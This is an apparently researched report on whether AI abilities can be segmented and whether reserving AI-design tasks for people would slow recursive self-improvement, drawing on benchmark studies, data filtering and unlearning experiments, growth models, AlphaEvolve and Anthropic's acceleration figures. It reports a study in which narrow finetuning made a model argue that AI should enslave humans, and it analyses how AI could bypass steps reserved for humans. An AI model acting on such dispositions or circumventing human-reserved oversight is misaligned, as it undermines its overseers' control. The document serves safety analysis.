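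Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested several explanations of the correlations on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The structure they settled on has a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. In simplified form, a model's result on one question is

result = a × g + b × f + error

Here g is the model's general ability, f is its ability on that benchmark, and a and b are how much the question depends on each. Of the explanations compared, the one with no general ability fitted the correlations worst. But the benchmark-specific abilities mattered too, and progress from making models larger could come with worse performance on some benchmarks.

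Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. It attributes such disagreements partly to sets of benchmarks that cover too few abilities. The three factors weren't independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

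A strong common factor shows that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but developers might still be able to build one ability without the rest. Richer hospitals tend to have both better surgeons and better radiologists, but any of them could close its radiology department and keep its surgeons. The models in these studies are general language models, and their developers wanted them to do well at everything. The studies leave out the systems that best illustrate separate abilities, such as Go programs, because those systems would have no score on most of the benchmarks.

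Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only raise that ability and improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Task segmentation would be close to impossible in the deep world but easy in the contingent world, where a developer could leave out the work needed for AI research.

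In Epoch AI's data, the common factor accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker factor was high for models that were good at acting as agents but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

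Krakauer also found signs of separate abilities after removing the common factor. Scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores on simple arithmetic problems correlated with scores on short programming tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample included only 19 models, and removing a common factor from only five tests tends to make the remaining correlations negative regardless of the models' abilities.

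### Training on one subject and testing on others

Experiments can show better than correlations whether abilities can be kept apart. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and its programming improves, the two abilities are connected in that model, even if its developers wanted to keep them separate.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains hadn't carried over to other subjects. To find out why, the group trained copies of one model, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement, trying the problems itself and receiving a reward when its final answer was correct.

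| Test (score in per cent) | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement and the other by imitation. Both became far better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved at programming, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations much more than reinforcement did.

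Training by imitation therefore produced a more specialized model, but not one that a company would want. Nobody chose which abilities it lost, and one of them was following instructions, which owners need to control a system. Training by reinforcement produced the model that was better at mathematics, but it also improved that model's programming.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) found the same connection in a smaller model. After reinforcement learning on 5,000 competition problems, its score on a set of short programming tasks rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, though the problems included almost no programming. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the quality of the answers, improved programming about as much as the competition problems did, and mathematics nearly as much. About 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of these gains.

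A model can't learn to program from 1,000 chat requests. It probably learned to during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous collection of text. The extra training made it better at using what it knew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) likewise describes the later stages of training as bringing out, more or less indiscriminately, abilities that a model already has from pretraining.

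If so, the connection between mathematics and programming depends on what the developers start with. A theorem prover made from a language model already has a good deal of programming ability, and training it further on proofs may bring that ability out. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would have no such ability to bring out.

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves towards people. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, and in some it argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure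 code for a computer security class.

This is a change in disposition rather than ability, but it matters to anyone who makes specialists out of general models. A company that adjusts how a model writes code may also change how the model treats people, and the company won't notice if it tests only the code. A system trained only on Go avoids this problem because it has learned nothing about people that further training could change.

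### General models in specialists' fields

Go and protein structure prediction provide the clearest evidence that an AI system can have one ability without others. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, and AlphaFold can't write a sentence about the proteins whose shapes it predicts. Neither system needed to understand language or know about people. Great skill therefore doesn't always require general intelligence, at least for problems with a precise form and plenty of data or a simulator to learn from.

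In language, the trend has been towards general models. Epoch AI recalls that models trained only to predict web text began to succeed at one language task after another that specialised models had dominated. Some prominent specialised models remained, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but Epoch AI thought that models that at least tried to do everything now dominated the field.

Narrow systems can still be useful alongside general models. AlphaFold is still narrow, and laboratories can still use it. But general models weaken the commercial reason to build new narrow systems, since a company that already pays for a general model may find that it does the specialized job well enough. General models also make it harder to limit which abilities a company gets. For example, a company that buys one to write software also gets the ability to translate text.

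### Leaving an ability out

One approach is to start with a general model and try to remove one ability while keeping the rest. Drexler's distillation instead starts with an almost empty learner and adds one subject. Researchers have tried three ways of removing abilities, which differ mainly in when the researchers intervene.

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored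 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models, whose training data left out an unwanted subject, did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of that subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers deliberately tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, those models took far longer to learn it than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

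Yet O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models did well when given passages that contained the answers. The models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. Methods that suppress a subject after training were better at preventing this, and combining them with filtering gave broader protection, though no combination withstood every attack.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They aimed to remove medicine and keep biology, which requires a much finer distinction than separating two distant subjects.

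The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. After whole-document filtering, it was equivalent to an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth. The filtered models did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, but their scores on biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. Filtering also became more effective as the models got larger. This is the most encouraging result of the group for task segmentation, because medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts.

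Filters make mistakes, however, and even a small amount of unwanted text can teach a large model something. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a place where they could delete it. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and trained it as follows:

1. When a passage was clearly about biology, it could change only the reserved part.
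2. When a passage was clearly about something else, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to do without it.
3. When they weren't sure, the passage could change the whole network.
4. After training, they set everything in the reserved part to zero.

This method improves on filtering in its third step. Once the reserved part has started to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology tends to end up there too, which corrects some labelling errors. In a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6 per cent, and the removal was roughly as durable as with filtering. The group also removed Spanish from small bilingual models, and less of it leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

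Researchers have extended this approach to larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related method to models of up to 32 billion parameters, whereas earlier experiments had used at most 5 billion. The method confines unwanted behaviour to a small add-on that developers can remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses models already made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

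Unlearning is applied after the model has learned everything, and it has been the least durable of the three methods. A little further training often brings the ability back, and O'Brien and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge could return even when the new training material was harmless and unrelated. Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. Developers have no reason to expect ordinary training to put each ability in its own part of the network, where they could cut it out.

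The filtering experiments targeted bodies of knowledge, which have their own vocabulary and appear mostly in certain kinds of text. Planning and careful reasoning, however, appear in texts as varied as novels, recipes, legal briefs and chemistry papers, so no filter could remove the examples without removing most of the text. These methods are therefore much better suited to removing knowledge from a model than to removing skills.

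### Good at mathematics and code, poor at AI research

A company might want a model that is excellent at proofs and programming but can't design its successor. Some evidence suggests this could happen even without special effort. The Claude models in Epoch AI's data were ahead on agentic tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, so a lead in one technical field doesn't guarantee a lead in another. AI research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check that judgement against.

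Training that relies on answer keys improves abilities of this kind less. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to get mathematics problems right, the share of comparisons it won on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4 per cent to about 30 per cent. The version trained on chat requests won 61 per cent, with similar scores in mathematics and programming. Conversation isn't research, but the gap suggests that a model can get much better at work with checkable answers while its judgement about open-ended questions improves more slowly.

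This sort of weakness would last only until developers decided to correct it. To make it permanent, the company could filter machine learning out of the pretraining data, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Medicine was easier to separate from related subjects. A medical article differs from a biology article in its terms and purpose, but the mathematics of training a neural network is ordinary calculus, linear algebra and statistics, and a program that trains one uses the same programming language and libraries as other scientific software.

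A cautious filter would remove much of what the company wanted to keep. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The rest were harmless but resembled the hazardous ones. If a filter were built to remove AI research, much of the harmless text it flagged would be good mathematics and code.

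Even if a filter succeeds, people can supply the missing information later. A developer who has filtered out pathogens can also try to keep papers about them away from the model. But an AI company has thousands of papers on machine learning, along with its own training programs and experimental results, and its engineers would routinely paste them into a conversation when they wanted help. A model excellent at mathematics and code is well placed to learn from them on the spot, just as the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about a passage on a subject they had not been trained on.

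The model may not need research judgement either, if people or another system provide it. For example, the training-code optimiser in the company with four specialists needs only programming skill to speed up the code that implements other people's ideas.

A more reliable option for the theorem prover is to train it from scratch on formal mathematics, as AlphaGo's developers trained a system for Go alone. Such a prover would be poor at AI research because it couldn't read a research paper or a training program. It would also miss whatever a prover gains from pretraining on human text, so it might perform worse than a general model. This option wouldn't work for the programming the company also wants, because a system that can write good programs of every kind can write the ones that train neural networks.

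## What withholding self-design does to the feedback loop

Even if a company can't build an AI model that lacks the ability to design AI, it can still reserve parts of AI research for people. Whether that stops runaway self-improvement depends on how much of the work people keep, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and whether AI can work around the steps it isn't allowed to take. The simplified model below, which borrows from economists' models of research, illustrates how these factors interact. It gives rough thresholds, not forecasts.

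### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl to work out how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it 50 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8 and the other 10 remain, so the project takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of about 8.5. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 10 days, so the speed-up can never pass 10. The same formula applies, with f = 0.5, to Gwern's share trader, for which approval takes half the time of each decision.

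A tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year. Amdahl's law also describes a single job with a fixed s, whereas in a runaway the AI gets better from one round to the next. We can't determine from the law alone whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later.

### When the loop accelerates

Let A be the amount of research work that AI can do on a fixed stock of computers, which rises as the software improves. Let E be the total research effort, by people and AI together. A common assumption is that

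growth rate of A = A^(−b) × E^c

The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. The ratio r = c/b is the *return to research*, roughly the number of times A doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles.

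If AI does all the research, E equals A and the growth rate is A^(c − b). Growth then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) made an early case for a fizzle, arguing that if a system's resistance to improvement rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence increases by a steady amount each year instead of exploding.

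Now let people keep a share a of the work, and let H be the amount of work they do:

E = H^a × A^(1 − a)

Under this rule, 1 per cent more human work raises total effort by a per cent, and 1 per cent more AI work raises it by 1 − a per cent. A shortage of human work hurts, but enough AI work can always make up for it. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = H^(ac) × A^(c(1 − a) − b)

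With a fixed number of people, only the second factor changes. Growth accelerates if that factor's exponent is positive, which means c(1 − a) > b, or r(1 − a) > 1. People therefore prevent the runaway by keeping at least 1 − 1/r of the work, which is one sixth if r is 1.2 and half if r is 2.

The next table shows the calculation for r = 1.2 (with b = 1 and c = 1.2), starting from a point where A doubles in a year.

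| Share that people keep | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for A to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| One sixth | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| One third | 14 months | 4 years | 20 years |

The three cases look similar for the first few years, so a company that withheld too little self-design work from its AI systems might not find out until the feedback loop was already fast.

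The share reflects how much an input affects the results, not how many tasks or job titles it covers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its exponent in a formula like this one. If a company kept a sixth of its research tasks for people but chose tasks that hardly affect the results, its value of a would be much smaller than one sixth.

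### When people's tasks are indispensable

More AI work can't always make up for missing human work. If only people may decide which training methods to try, a million extra proposals won't help while they wait for a decision. A harmonic combination describes this case:

1/E = a/H + (1 − a)/A

This is Amdahl's law again, with H set to 1, a in place of 1 − f, and A in place of s. As A grows, the last term approaches zero and E approaches H/a but never exceeds it. The growth rate of A is then at most A^(−b) × (H/a)^c, which falls towards zero as A rises, so growth eventually slows for any value of r.

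Growth can speed up considerably before it slows. If r = 2 (b = 1 and c = 2), people keep a tenth of the work, and H and A both start at 1, the growth rate of A climbs to 2.8 times its starting value by the time A has grown ninefold. It then declines, returning to its starting value when A reaches 81. If A was doubling once a year at the start, it reaches 81 in about three and a half years, compared with a little over six at a constant growth rate.

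The cap disappears if AI work can replace the reserved work. Effort is then E = aH + (1 − a)A, and once A is large the human part hardly matters. Growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, even if people nominally keep 90 per cent of the work. Whether AI can get around the reserved steps therefore matters more than how many there are. In the company with four specialists, reserving new training methods for people achieves little if the training-code optimiser can get the same gains by making the old methods more efficient.

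Cunningham and colleagues analyse what happens when two algorithms must both run but AI can improve only one of them. Suppose each uses half the computing power. Even if AI cuts the computing power one needs to almost nothing, the total only halves, so overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They call this a "growth spurt". Some programs also have natural ceilings, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A company that kept the optimiser and shut down the method proposer would be relying on this kind of spurt.

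### Estimates of the return to research

The most recent estimate of r comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Tadepalli compares growth in the efficiency of AI software, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives an r of 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of 1.

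*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a median of 1.2 for r and a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r separately for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli lists these alongside a figure for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated using the rule that people must keep 1 − 1/r of the work.

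| Estimate | Central r | Range | Share people must keep at the central r | At the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 17% | 72% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 47% | 69% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21% | 52% |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | None | 11% |

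These figures are too uncertain to base a rule on. People might need to keep anywhere from none to nearly three quarters of the work. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. One group whose work Tadepalli uses retrained old kinds of model with and without later inventions. It found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on models getting larger, and that the remaining gains came to a factor of only 2.6. If only those remaining gains would continue on a fixed stock of computers, r is about 0.1 and there is no runaway to prevent. The fastest rate of improvement Tadepalli uses would make r about 1.4.

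The measures of effort have problems too. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only a company's own staff and computers leaves out the academic research it draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

Tadepalli's model comes closest to task segmentation. It treats the tasks that only people can do as hard to replace, but lets AI take over more of them as it improves. A runaway then requires AI labour to get cheaper fast enough and the share of tasks left to people to shrink fast enough. At the central estimates, that share falls by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling of total research. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of a runaway.

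If a rule kept the human share fixed, the second requirement would fail, and no gain in efficiency could produce a runaway in this model. That supports withholding self-design, provided the reserved tasks are hard to replace. Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency instead, because it is closer to the threshold. Lowering its return by about 6 per cent is enough at the central estimate, but at the top of the range it would take about 60 per cent. The company would then start by restricting its optimiser, which looks like the less harmful of its two AI research systems.

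### The dispute over bottlenecks

Limited computing power may already constrain the loop as reserved tasks are meant to. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power that software alone can't create. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing has an exponent of about two thirds in research effort. With a fixed stock of computers, the return to research is then only a third of r, so their own estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. If they are right, the loop would die out even without reserved tasks, unless r were above 3.

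That calculation still assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much it can. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should buy much more of it, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

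Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce computing if the elasticity is above 1, but computing eventually becomes a hard limit if it is below 1. The harmonic formula has an elasticity of one half.

Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they measured computing directly. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the company's largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Although the price of a calculation has fallen quickly, the largest models have grown so much that a full-sized experiment has become more expensive. The first figure applies if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but if they have to test ideas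 at full size, a software-only runaway looks implausible.

The data can't show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both results could be wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

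Even where a hard limit exists, it may be too high to help. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A society living through that speedup would hardly be able to tell it from a runaway. A harmonic formula that gives computing and labour equal weight would allow only a doubling.

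Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these questions by estimating how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point, and estimate that the recent gain is roughly 9 per cent and rising.

All this evidence is about computing, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for research tasks reserved for people. Tadepalli's central figure for how well one research task can replace another, 0.61, comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. How well other tasks can replace the reserved ones is the most important unknown for task segmentation, and it depends partly on which tasks a company reserves.

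### Human work and human delay

The harmonic formula assumes that more progress always needs more human work. That may not be true of approval meetings, which can take an hour whether the proposal is a small change or a complete redesign. In that case, meetings limit how often the feedback loop repeats, but not how much progress each cycle adds.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, although each trip around the feedback loop takes time. He calls this the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Any fixed minimum generation time therefore rules this out, however much capability each cycle adds.

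In one of Ord's examples, from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, because the researchers run on the computers they improve. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If each doubling also needs a month of human review, the intervals become 25 months, 13, 7, 4 and so on, and settle at just over one month. The computers' speed then stays finite, but it still ends up growing about 4,000-fold a year.

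Growth can be even faster if later cycles bring more than a doubling. Ord stresses that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. A mandatory review would therefore reliably slow the loop only if it also limited how much could change between reviews.

### Growing inputs and companies that reserve nothing

So far H has stayed fixed, but a company can reassign its researchers. Before AI helps, they are spread over all the company's tasks. Once AI has taken over nine tenths of the tasks, all the researchers can work on the remaining tenth, so each reserved task gets ten times as much attention. H rises from 1 to 10, and the ceiling H/a rises from 10 to 100. In the earlier example with r = 2, growth would peak at about 28 times its original rate instead of 2.8.

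A company can also hire more researchers. When indispensable tasks limit the loop and the human workforce grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at r times that of the workforce. If the number of researchers doubles every year and r is 1.2, A grows about 2.3-fold a year. That is fast, but the rate stays constant and depends on how quickly the company hires.

More computers are a bigger problem if AI can partly make up for human work. With r = 1.2, a company that reserves a quarter of the work is above the threshold of one sixth, but each doubling of its computers eventually brings nine doublings of A. If it reserves half the work, each doubling of its computers brings only one and a half doublings of A. A share that barely prevents a runaway can still allow extremely fast growth as long as people keep building data centres.

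Better AI also brings in money for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Reserving software research tasks for people would weaken the technological loop, but the economic loop would continue.

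The threshold applies to each developer separately. Suppose every company but one reserves a third of the work, with r = 1.2 and AI work able to make up for human work. If the company that reserves nothing starts with the same number of computers but software only a tenth as efficient, it still overtakes the others after about nine years. If it instead has equally good software but a tenth of the computers, and relies entirely on AI for its research, its first doubling takes nearly sixteen years. Limiting such a developer's computers is therefore much more effective than keeping a lead over it in software.

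## How much AI already contributes to designing AI

A company can reserve self-design tasks for people only if it can identify those tasks. In the company with four specialists, the training-code optimiser and the chip-layout system were already hard to classify. Real systems are harder to classify because a single one may do several of these jobs.

### One system for mathematics, chips and training code

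AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. The user describes a problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple program that solves it badly, along with an evaluator, a program that scores attempted solutions. The search then imitates natural selection, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains:

1. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and alters them.
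2. The evaluator scores the altered programs.
3. The system stores the results and starts the next round from the better ones.

The procedure is the same whatever the subject. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best earlier method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, takes 49. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it 20 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also lists what the same system did for Google's own computers:

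- It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. This made one routine in Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster and cut their training time by 1 per cent.
- It sped up FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, by up to 32.5 per cent.
- It wrote a scheduling rule for data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.
- It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming AI chip.

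AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its programs, so by shortening Gemini's training it helps to produce its own next version. This completes a self-improvement loop, but the gain was small. Making the routine 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent of the total training time. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the routine took up about a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. At the rate of progress Tadepalli assumes, AI software becomes 1 per cent more efficient roughly every four days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

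AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication matrix algorithm indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such algorithms with gradient-based optimisation, the technique that also trains neural networks. Over 15 rounds of changes, it altered the program's optimiser, its starting weights, the measure of error it tries to reduce, and other settings. A method proposer would work on the same things. Someone who saw only the edits would have had trouble telling whether the goal was a theorem or a better language model.

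Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve is helping to design the company's next generation of AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. In July 2026 Google opened it to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists designing a microchip, planning a delivery network and optimising the training architecture of a large AI model as examples of suitable problems.

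So whether AlphaEvolve is designing AI depends on the program and evaluator the customer supplies. Google could inspect these and refuse jobs that train neural networks, which would stop Klarna's use but not the mathematician's. It would be much harder to stop people from using a published matrix algorithm in a training program.

People still do the work that comes before the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, because they often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what it produced.

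### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions can be scored. Anthropic uses its Claude models much more broadly, and in June 2026 it published figures on how much of its work they do. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

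Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. Still,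 on a job the training-code optimiser might do, the models went from roughly human to far better than human in a year.

Faster code doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that the people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on a task well suited to AI.

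Claude can also run experiments that nobody has specified step by step. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of finding out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

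According to Anthropic, Claude still lacks the judgement to choose goals, and people are better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To measure part of this, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model from November 2025.

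Those moments favour the model, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were good and half were bad, Mythos Preview would do better about 42 per cent of the time. Its advice would still be useful, but a research group that always followed it would probably do worse than one that followed its own researchers.

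### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. In a document released to the public in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the document was less definite. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly exceed two.

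METR's staff read the private version during eleven weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October. They also examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

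The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

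METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it is quite unsure of this estimate. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If the pace has doubled and the 80 per cent estimate is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Readers can't check METR's attribution of Anthropic's speedup to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have fairly good grounds to believe that Anthropic has sped up, and weaker grounds to believe that it has doubled its pace. They have to rely mostly on METR's word that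 AI is the reason.

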